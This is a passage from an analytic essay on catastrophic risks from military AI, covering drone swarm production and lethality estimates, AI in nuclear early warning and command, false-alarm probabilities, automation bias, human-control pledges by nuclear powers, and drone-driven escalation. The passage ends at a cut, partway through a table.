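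Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could build enough drones for a catastrophic attack. In 2019 Janes, a defence information company, forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. The consumer market was much larger, at around five million drones in 2020 and an expected 9.6 million in 2030. The researchers accepted that an attack on a catastrophic scale could become possible if all those commercial factories switched to autonomous weapons, but they took the small military market as a sign that procuring enough would be hard.

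Maas and colleagues also considered how drone swarms might still cause a catastrophe on this scale. Each drone might carry a more powerful weapon and kill dozens of people, but the supply of that weapon would then become the limit. Governments might greatly expand production if they thought swarms would decide a war between equals. The US Navy was already discussing in 2020 how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones. They still judged such a catastrophe unlikely in the near future, unless political, economic or technological conditions changed.

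### Drone production in 2025 and 2026

Conditions did change, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. By July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most of these are first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), published in late November, puts the year's output of that type alone at 8 to 9 million.

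At 10 million a year, Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in under two hours. Janes's forecast was presumably about larger military aircraft and may have been reasonable for those, but it was a poor guide to how many armed drones a country at war could build. Ukraine now makes more drones a year than the consumer market was expected to sell in 2030. Its officials have reasons to advertise their industry, but even if the true figure is half what they claim, Ukraine could make two million drones in less than five months.

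Figures for Russia come mostly from Ukraine and seem to cover mainly larger, long-range drones. Russia launched over 100,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, up from about 15,000 in the previous two years combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb missile and drone strikes* (2025). Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's order for 2026 above 100,000 and says Russia is betting on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. Fratsyvir's *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (2026) reports Zelensky's claim that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on attack drones in 2027. That is thirty times the $400 million it would cost to kill a million people at Aguirre's rates, so money is not the main obstacle either.

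China's military drone output is harder to establish. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports that Ukraine aims to make over 30 million a year, more than China, Russia and the United States combined, but gives no separate figure for China. China makes most of the world's consumer drones, so its factories could probably match Ukraine's numbers if its government wanted them to.

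The war also allows a rough check on Aguirre's assumption of two drones per death. *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2025) reports that Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million first-person-view drones in 2025. *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (Kyiv Post, 2026) gives an official count for the same year of nearly 820,000 successful drone strikes and more than 240,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured. Three million drones would be about twelve for each soldier killed or seriously injured.

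The comparison is crude. It may understate how deadly drones would be against civilians, because many strikes hit vehicles and equipment, armies do not use every drone in the year they receive it, and soldiers in trenches are harder to hit than unprepared civilians. It may also overstate the death toll, because the count includes the injured and comes from one side in a war. Taken at face value, it implies that a million casualties would require about 12.5 million drones, or fifteen months of production at Ukraine's 2026 rate. Aguirre's estimate would then overstate the drones' effectiveness by a factor of six or more, but one medium-sized country could still produce enough of them.

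The threshold also allows the deaths to accumulate over several years. If the Ukrainian count is right, four years of drone warfare at the 2025 pace would kill or badly injure nearly a million soldiers. That toll would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition, because the casualties would all be in one region and many would survive. But it suggests that steady attrition could kill on this scale more easily than the sudden massed attack that campaigners usually describe.

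Most of Ukraine's drones still need pilots, so they are not weapons of mass destruction in Aguirre's sense: doubling the number of strikes would take roughly twice as many pilots. Software like that in the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia could remove this limit. In 2023 the main barrier looked like a shortage of drones, but now it is more likely to be the lack of software that works reliably without a pilot, along with the difficulty of getting short-range drones to distant targets.

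### Range, shelter and defence

The critic who disputed Aguirre's figures on nuclear war also doubted that swarms could kill so many civilians. The cheapest drones have a short range, and longer-range ones cost several times as much, so a cheap swarm released from one place could threaten only a small area. Most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any given time. Others would take cover once they knew of the attack, as people do under bombardment, and the drones would soon run out of power. Governments could also install defences, including drones that attack other drones. The critic thought an order for hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines was too large for any terrorist group.

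Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative, objecting that it assumed attacking weapons would improve little and governments would protect every crowded place, and that it considered only drones. The critic answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences. Aguirre argued that even if the critic was right, the cost of protection and the fear would be serious harms from allowing the weapons to exist. The two largely agreed on terrorism. Aguirre thought that smaller states were a greater danger than terrorists for attacks killing a thousand people or more, though weapons sold to states can later reach other groups.

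Ukraine's production supports the critic's point about range. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts current output of long-range drones at about 300 a day, or some 110,000 a year. That is roughly one in ninety of the drones Ukraine makes. The rest are mostly short-range weapons for use near a front line. Aguirre allowed for the problem by doubling the price, but nobody knows what it would cost to bring two million short-range drones within reach of people in several regions. Maas and colleagues also left the question of delivery open.

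The evidence on defence is mixed. *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (UNN, 2026) reports that Ukraine was making over 1,500 interceptor drones a day in December 2025 and January 2026, so defences can grow quickly too. But these interceptors are for large Russian attack drones, and a Ukrainian charity quoted in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) puts their price at just under $2,000 each. If a defender used one against every $100 drone, the defence would cost up to twenty times as much as the attack. Stopping a large swarm would therefore take a much cheaper defence, or walls and roofs, which supports the critic's argument about shelter.

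### What it would take to kill everyone

A million deaths is a low threshold for researchers who study extinction. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin asks what it would take to kill the entire population, which he rounds up to ten billion. If each drone destroys itself and kills at most one person, that would take at least ten billion drones. At $30 each, the price of a cheap consumer model in 2018, they would cost $300 billion, excluding delivery. Turchin doubted that a superpower would pay more than $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost $10 or less, even if every one succeeded.

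Turchin derived four conditions from this and other objections. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, perhaps below $1 each, and defences would have to lag behind. Major militaries would have to adopt swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. Artificial general intelligence would have to arrive late enough for armies to build the swarms first. Turchin guessed that the chance of extinction through drone swarms was about 1%, and thought they were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war. According to Maas and colleagues, Turchin and David Denkenberger predicted elsewhere that even very large drone forces would be more likely to cause widespread instability than catastrophic destruction.

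Maas and colleagues cite Turchin's price of $1 when discussing how cheap drones would need to be to cause a catastrophe by their own definition. But the thresholds for a million deaths and for extinction are very different. For a million deaths, a price of $100 is low enough, because the total cost is small beside a large military budget. For extinction, Ukraine would need a thousand years at its present output to supply one drone per person, on Turchin's figures. The growth in production since 2023 therefore seriously weakens the case against drones causing a million deaths, but extinction by drones remains about as remote as before.

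### Genocide and attacks on infrastructure

Maas and colleagues left several possibilities for further research, including genocide and mass repression. The critic's objections are much weaker in these cases. A government killing part of its own population already controls the territory, has time, and faces people with few means of defence, so the short range of cheap drones matters less. Aguirre warned that autonomous weapons could select victims by ethnicity, language or clothing, and that this might ease the moral qualms of those ordering the killing. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* also warns that such weapons could target people by perceived race or religious dress.

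Maas and colleagues would not count a genocide in one country as a global catastrophe, even if it killed more than a million people, because they require deaths in several regions. People have committed genocide without autonomous weapons, but the weapons might make it more likely, or make it possible with fewer willing participants. Nobody can yet tell from experience whether they would. A ruler could also use armed machines to hold on to power indefinitely.

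Attacks on infrastructure could do harm far beyond their targets. Maas and colleagues mention shipping canals, internet connection points and the farming regions that feed many countries. If governments ever use geoengineering to cool the planet, an attack that stopped the programme could make temperatures rise again very fast. But such attacks do not obviously need autonomous weapons, and Maas and colleagues could not say whether any would kill a million people. They also left open the possibility that drones could carry chemical or biological weapons, in which case the number of deaths would depend mainly on the weapons carried. As the critic pointed out, missiles and bombers can carry these too.

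### Why most researchers look to indirect effects

The states best able to build a swarm of millions of drones either have nuclear weapons or have enemies or allies that do. If one of them used a swarm to kill hundreds of thousands of people in a rival's cities, the rival or its allies might well respond with nuclear weapons, and the nuclear war could kill far more people than the drones had. One participant in the discussion of Aguirre's essay expected that, in the medium term, autonomous weapons would threaten a global catastrophe mainly by escalating a conflict to nuclear war, unless they could reproduce themselves. For this reason most researchers treat military AI as a risk factor, even though a shortage of drones is no longer a good reason to doubt that they could carry out mass killing. Maas and colleagues saw a significantly higher potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI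 and nuclear weapons, and devoted much of their chapter to how AI could make nuclear weapons more likely to be used.

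## AI in nuclear warning, command and control

Nuclear forces must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, which American officials call the "always/never" rule. These requirements conflict because extra checks make a mistaken launch less likely but take time, and an attack could kill the president or cut communications before anyone completes them. AI might ease this conflict by making warnings clearer, or worsen it by rushing or misleading the people who receive them.

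The American system is the best documented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counts more than 250 separate programmes in it, which together control over 3,700 nuclear weapons. Other countries' systems differ. Maas and colleagues note that Britain's, for example, serves only submarines and plays no part in conventional operations.

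### From warning to launch

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows the American system through a hypothetical Russian first strike. Missiles fired from another continent would give 15 to 30 minutes' warning. Hypersonic weapons, and missiles fired from submarines or from nearby, might give only a few minutes. If the president wants to fire back before the warheads land, every step of the response has to fit into that time.

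Infrared satellites would probably give the first sign of an attack, and ground radars would then pick up the missiles. Because a single instrument can be wrong, the system checks its readings against independent kinds of sensor. Computers have sifted these signals since the 1950s. More recently, the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered data, and developers are exploring whether AI could rule out false signals such as space debris and reflected sunlight.

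Officers then assess the warning in a series of secure calls known as threat conferences. In the first, they consider only whether the data point to a real attack. In 1979 a training tape caused a false warning at the North American air defence command, and the process stopped at this stage. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could speed up the assessment. It could compare sensor data with records of earlier missile launches and add intelligence on how ready an adversary's forces are.

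If signs of a missile attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase containing the war plans and communications equipment, and the president confirms his identity with codes on a card. He can choose a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. AI could help draft these options quickly, and machine learning already helps sort the satellite images that the US military uses to pick targets.

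AI could also advise the president directly, and Long describes how this might happen gradually. The president's main aid is now a paper binder, the Black Book. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, then link them to databases, then add software that predicts what the president wants to know. Finally, the software could recommend a course of action and list its pros and cons, as human advisers do. Long thinks each change could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

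The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn a launch order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including radio signals that reach submerged submarines. Crews check that the message is authentic, and two people must act together to launch. Most weapons also have electronic locks that need a separate code. Commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can stop a land-based missile after launch. AI could find new routes for messages if an attack damaged the network, and Long considers this use fairly safe. He considers a system that would redirect other missiles in real time when one failed among the riskier uses, even if the president had to authorise it first.

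It is hard to establish how much of this already exists. Most participants in the workshop behind the Federation's 2025 report thought that AI was already part of early warning and signals processing. Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon project that produced Maven, found no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. A year later, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. The workshop's examples were mostly programs that follow rules written by people, which many would not call AI today. Outsiders cannot settle the rest of the disagreement because of secrecy.

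How long leaders have to respond to a warning depends on policy as well as missile speed. The United States deliberately does not reveal whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions, or only after absorbing the whole attack. A government confident that enough of its weapons and commanders would survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that a change of doctrine might give leaders more time at less risk than AI would. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

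### Five routes to nuclear use

Maas and colleagues use a scheme by the scholar James Johnson to sort the ways a conflict can turn nuclear by what the people involved intend. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly raises the stakes to gain an advantage. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on wrong information or crosses a line it did not know mattered to the other side. Accidental escalation comes from technical or human failure, without a deliberate and informed decision. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into nuclear war.

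AI could contribute to each of these in several ways. The table matches five of those ways to the types of escalation they would most likely cause.

| Route | Example | Likely type of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Software launches missiles after misreading its sensors | Accidental |
| Compressed human decisions | Leaders fire before they can check a warning | Inadvertent or accidental |
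| Failures in peripheral systems | A power failure blinds a radar during a crisis and looks like sabotage | Accidental or inadvertent |
| Corrupted information | A forged speech convinces leaders that an attack is coming | Inadvertent, or catalytic if a third party forged it |
| Cyberattack | A state disables its rival's command system before striking | Intentional, or catalytic if a third party poses as the rival |

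The best-known attempt at automation is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which dates from the late Cold War. Soviet leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with only a few human operators involved. Long argues that Soviet leaders delegated to an algorithm because they had no clear order of succession and did not trust their generals. American presidents could prepare for their own death by naming successors or delegating authority to commanders.

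Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But it also created a new danger, that false signs of attack would coincide with a break in communications. Heavy conventional bombing of the capital might cause both. Long thinks a modern ruler in a similar position might be tempted by an AI that imitates his own judgement and would take over if he were killed. Some American commentators have called for a US Dead Hand, but according to Maas and colleagues, senior US defence officials have ruled it out.

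Automation can shorten the time for human decisions even when people still make them. If AI speeds up conventional fighting, leaders may have to judge faster whether a strike was meant to disarm them. They may also believe that a rival's warning system can launch missiles by itself, which would give them less reason to hope that someone on the other side will notice a mistake. That belief could cause a rushed decision even if the rival had never built such a system. Some participants in the 2025 workshop also feared that AI meant to give leaders more time would have the opposite effect, because quick analysis encourages quick decisions.

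The peripheral systems include power grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. None of them orders a launch, but nuclear forces depend on them. Shanahan worries most about errors that spread. One AI model might wrongly label an object in an image, a second might use the label to assess what enemy forces are doing, and a third might summarise that assessment for a commander. By the time the error reached the president, everyone in the room might be unaware that AI had been involved. Military systems often serve both conventional and nuclear forces, which adds to the danger. Hays gives the example of the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders, which in practice are used mainly for conventional communication.

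An enemy or a third party might corrupt information by forging a video of a leader, tampering with a warning system's training data, or planting false reports where intelligence analysts will find them. Careless design can also corrupt it. In the 2025 Federation of American Scientists report, the nuclear policy analyst Jon Wolfsthal compares a green box on a screen that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected", though both could describe the same event. In the past, officials took great care over such wording, but an AI that summarised events for leaders would have to choose it in seconds.

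Cyberattacks are dangerous partly because the victim often cannot tell who is responsible or what they want. A spy reading messages and a saboteur preparing to block them may look alike at first. If the hacked network also carries nuclear orders, its owner might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming attack. AI makes cyberattacks faster, more precise and easier to carry out on a large scale. It also helps defenders, and Maas and colleagues were unsure which side would gain more.

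AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles could also tempt a state to strike first, but that danger arises outside the command system.

### How far to trust an alarm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was faulty and did not report an attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or poorly tested automation. If the Soviet leadership had launched its missiles because of the alarm, the escalation would have been inadvertent, since a technical fault would have led people to make a deliberate decision on false information.

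Many people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. This may overstate his role, since his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it. But he had a good statistical reason to doubt the warning.

Suppose a warning system judges once an hour whether an attack is under way, and the chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. It would then give a false alarm about every fourteen months.

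In 100 million such hours there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. There would also be about 10,000 false alarms. Of the 10,099 alarms in total, only 99 would be real, or about 1%. In general:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99 × P(attack) ÷ [0.99 × P(attack) + 0.0001 × P(no attack)]

If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per hour, there would be 1,000 attacks in a million such hours. The system would detect 990 of them and give about 100 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms would then be real, even though the detector had not changed. The table also includes a detector that gives a tenth as many false alarms.

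| Invented case | Chance of attack each hour | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Calm, better detector | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis, better detector | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

An officer who hears that a warning system catches 99% of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. In calm times, the actual probability is about 1%. In a crisis, the officer's estimate would be much closer to the truth, but about one alarm in eleven would still be false, and launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake.

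The figures also show how corrupted intelligence can make a false alarm more dangerous. Leaders estimate the chance of an attack from intelligence about the other side's forces and intentions. If forged or badly analysed intelligence convinced them that the chance was one in a thousand when it was really one in a million, they would think an alarm 91% likely to be real when the correct figure was 1%. So AI that produced such intelligence could contribute to a mistaken launch without affecting the warning system.

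A second sensor helps greatly if it is independent. If both sensors have the error rates in the first row and both sound the alarm in calm times, the chance of a real attack is about 99%. But if one in ten of the signals that fool the first sensor also fools the second, the chance falls to about 9%. Software that processed the data from both sensors could introduce this kind of shared error, for instance if its developers had trained it on the same faulty examples. Hays stresses that any software combining the data must keep the independent confirmation intact.

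### Why a human veto may not help

Aguirre, in a background paper for the 2025 workshop, concludes that refusals like Petrov's are hard and rare, which suggests that keeping a person in charge may not be enough. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Workshop participants noted that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to. Aguirre expects this tendency to be stronger in a nuclear crisis, because people rely more on technology when time is short and the stakes are high. They would also have only minutes to verify an AI's output.

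The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often false alarms occur and how often people act on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false alarms occur in one hour in 10,000 and that people would act on one in a hundred of them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then one in a million per hour. Now suppose a new AI system cuts false alarms to a tenth of that rate, but people trust it so much that they would act on one false alarm in five. The chance rises to one in 500,000 per hour, twice as high as before, even though there are fewer false alarms.

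Some of that extra trust would be reasonable, because an alarm from a better detector is more likely to be true. But trust becomes dangerous when it grows faster than accuracy. This could easily happen with a system that rarely gives false alarms, because officers would get little practice in rejecting them. They might also lose the skill to judge the raw data themselves, as the workshop's participants feared.

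A veto is also of little use if the person has nothing to compare the machine's output with. An officer who doubts an alarm might check the latest intelligence on the enemy's forces. If AI had also produced that intelligence, perhaps from the same data, the two could agree even if there were no attack. Kimball raises a similar problem at a later stage, when commanders under pressure may consider only the options an algorithm gives them.

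The evidence for all this comes mostly from outside the nuclear field. Researchers have documented automation bias in other kinds of work, but no public data show how officers at a nuclear warning post behave when an AI advises them. The Cold War record can't show how reliably people reject false alarms. They rejected those of 1979 and 1983, but if they had accepted one, there might be nobody left to study it, so the record would look reassuring whether or not people were reliable. Aguirre also mentions the opposite error, in which people distrust a machine so much that they ignore useful analysis.

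It may be possible to reduce automation bias. Participants in the Federation's 2026 discussion wanted the government to test people and AI working together, since testing the software alone shows little about what a tired officer will do with its output. The 2025 report recommends training staff to think critically about AI under stress, though neither measure would give them more time to think.

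### The case for AI in the warning system

The existing system makes mistakes too, and Long thinks AI would do better at some tasks. American early warning is already highly automated, and he judges the risk that AI would cause a false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk from current methods. If a detector produces one false alarm in 10,000 hours on average, a two-week crisis has about a 3% chance of including one. A detector with a tenth of that false-alarm rate would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. AI might have spared Petrov his decision. Hays adds that if clearer data settled the question sooner, the president could use the time saved to consult more people.

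Long also sees benefits in other parts of the system. Machine learning already sorts images for targeting, and he knows of no dangerous results so far. It may prevent errors like the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI could also predict when equipment will fail and help prevent lapses like those of 2007, when the US Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons and components. A mistake in a maintenance schedule is also much easier to catch and correct than one in an attack warning.

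Su and colleagues report a common objection that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI on, while Long writes that early warning can draw on extensive historical data. These claims largely concern different tasks. An AI can learn what a missile launch looks like because sensors have recorded many of them. But sensors have never recorded a nuclear missile attack, and there are few examples to show an AI what a government intends when it moves its forces in a crisis. This suggests that AI will be more reliable at detecting missiles than at advising a president. Developers could add crises generated by language models to the training data, but an AI would learn only the patterns in those models' output from them.

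A government might also use better technology to catch more attacks rather than to reduce false alarms. Making any detector more sensitive reduces the number of attacks it misses but increases false alarms. Su and colleagues note that states also fear false negatives, or missed attacks, from fast or stealthy weapons, and that this fear could push them to adopt AI sooner and more widely. A state with a small arsenal that one surprise attack could destroy has the strongest reason to choose a more sensitive system.

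Speed may not be an advantage. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and gives both sides time to hold back. Hays points out that the locks on nuclear weapons work partly by causing delay, as their designers intended.

The most frightening possibility, a machine that decides by itself to launch, has the least evidence behind it. Maas and colleagues knew of no state that had automated its launch decisions and found few that seemed interested. China did not appear to be pursuing this through its military AI programmes. Shanahan reached a similar view two years later. These findings carry limited weight because the field is so secret; outsiders learned about Perimeter, for example, only after the Cold War. Still, the more likely danger today is that a person will order a launch after AI has left them less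 time to think or distorted the information they rely on.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised in a United Nations working paper to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, but the word "informing" could extend the promise to early warning and intelligence. According to Shanahan, the US State Department later put a similar sentence into the draft of its international declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

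In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a non-binding commitment that, in Shanahan's paraphrase, AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch.

The United States has gone further in its own law and policy. In its 2025 defence act, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. In March 2025 General Cotton of Strategic Command told the Senate that the United States would always keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This commitment has much the same scope as the one in the 2022 paper. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 report, four of the five major nuclear powers have made statements in favour of human control. Russia has not, although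 there are signs that its officials hold similar views.

The UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that, until all nuclear weapons are gone, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command and communicate with them, including any that use AI (text in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly*, 2026). Such resolutions do not bind states, but this demand covers whole command systems and so goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed.

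Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. They were not surprised, given these states' long-standing resistance to rules on their arsenals. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI because that resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The vote suggests that the nuclear powers would each rather decide for themselves what human control requires. It therefore need not mean that Washington has given up human control, which remains its stated policy.

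The most recent understanding is also the vaguest. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and on 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

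Bessent's versions of the rule cover different decisions. One would require people to take part in any military decision that AI makes, including a drone's choice of target. Another would require them to take part only in launching a major operation, so one officer could approve a campaign and leave thousands of later decisions to software. Without a text, nobody can say which version the two presidents meant. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks quoted, though a nuclear strike would clearly count as a major military action.

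Several experts think that promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions miss the main danger. Long calls such agreements important, but also "the lowest-hanging fruit". Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to it. Su and colleagues add that each country has its own idea of what "human control" means. Shanahan's more basic objection is that banning automated launch is fairly easy, and agreement on it draws attention away from AI that shapes what leaders believe. A president who launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning from an AI would still have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made.

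The critics' own proposals concern the earlier steps. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (software that produces text or images) in assessments that support nuclear planning. Kimball proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. A government could adopt most of these measures by itself, but proving to a rival that it had done so would be much harder, because inspectors would need to see parts of the command system that every nuclear state keeps secret.

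## How military AI could make war between nuclear powers more likely

Leaders are most likely to act on a false warning of nuclear attack when they are already in a crisis. Military AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if it had no role in nuclear command, by making crises between nuclear powers more frequent or harder to stop, or by giving one side a reason to strike early. Any of these effects would weaken strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to rush its decisions.

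### The political cost of sending machines

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start because machines take over the jobs in which soldiers die. A government that loses fewer soldiers faces less opposition at home, so it fights in cases where it would once have held back. It can wage a war of aggression against a much weaker country with little public protest, and it is more willing to risk a limited clash with an equal, which can sometimes escalate.

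Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that military AI could make war more likely even if the weapons work as intended. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the machines comply with basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than soldiers would. Better engineering then makes the problem worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. They also expect countries that cannot kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination. As a remedy, they propose requiring armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield.

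In 2025, Simmons-Edler, Rajan, Badman and others suggested another motive for war. Nobody can be sure in peacetime how well these weapons will work, so governments may overestimate them, spend heavily for fear of falling behind, and look for a conflict to test them in. It is hard to imagine a government provoking a nuclear power for this reason when it could test its weapons in someone else's war.

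The war in Ukraine casts doubt on the idea that machines will replace soldiers, at least in wars between armies of similar strength. Drones now do much of the killing, but infantry are still fighting and dying. Future armies may not need infantry.

There is better evidence that leaders use force more readily when their own people are safe. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. MIT News quotes his conclusion that countries are widening "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". But sending a drone to watch a disputed border is a much smaller decision than fighting a nuclear power. The decision to fight depends, as Aguirre's critic argued, on national interests.

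### What officers did after losing a drone

Whether small clashes grow depends on how the victim responds. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with 28 people who had military experience, split into seven teams that each played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard were dead. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

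All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small number, but this split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven were going to recommend strikes regardless of the deaths, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35.

The teams' discussions help explain the result. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said one officer, and others joked about sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on a team that had lost its crew said the gloves were off. Anger played some part, but the teams talked mostly about practical aims, such as preventing further attacks and not looking weak. Those who had lost a drone shared these aims, but they thought diplomacy or a show of force would be enough and that a strike might start a war.

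Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario, randomly varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot had survived.

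These experiments involved American officers and remotely piloted aircraft, and no opposing team could respond to the players' moves. Presidents, or Russian or Chinese officers, might choose differently. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses might provoke a harsher response, and in another war game he found that countries may shoot down more drones if they expect little retaliation. One of the teams that lost a drone planned to escort later flights with fighter jets and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. A second missile might then have killed a pilot or obliged the United States to carry out its threat.

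Some real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump remarked that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. Neither comparison is as controlled as the experiment. For example, Russia may have been less patient when it lost the jet because Turkey had already shot down its drone.

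More recent wars show that restraint over a single drone may be weak evidence that later conflicts will stay limited. The United States did not bomb Iran for shooting one down in 2019, but it went to war in 2026, with Iran's nuclear programme at stake. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for several days. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the fighting quickly expanded to include Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. Both countries used drones alongside crewed aircraft and missiles, so the clash doesn't show what drones alone would have done. It stopped well short of nuclear war, but its rapid growth is a reason to doubt that fights between nuclear powers will stay small.

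### More clashes, fewer deaths, or the reverse

Like Simmons-Edler and colleagues, Lin-Greenberg expects conflict to become more frequent, but he argues in *Game of Drones* and later in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that drones also make it less intense, because they reduce the pressure to retaliate. Small clashes could therefore increase while expected deaths from large wars fall, and people who argue about whether drones "cause war" are often talking about different things.

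The table uses invented numbers, including 10 million deaths in a large war, and excludes deaths in the small clashes.

| Invented case | Clashes per decade | Chance that a clash becomes a large war | Expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
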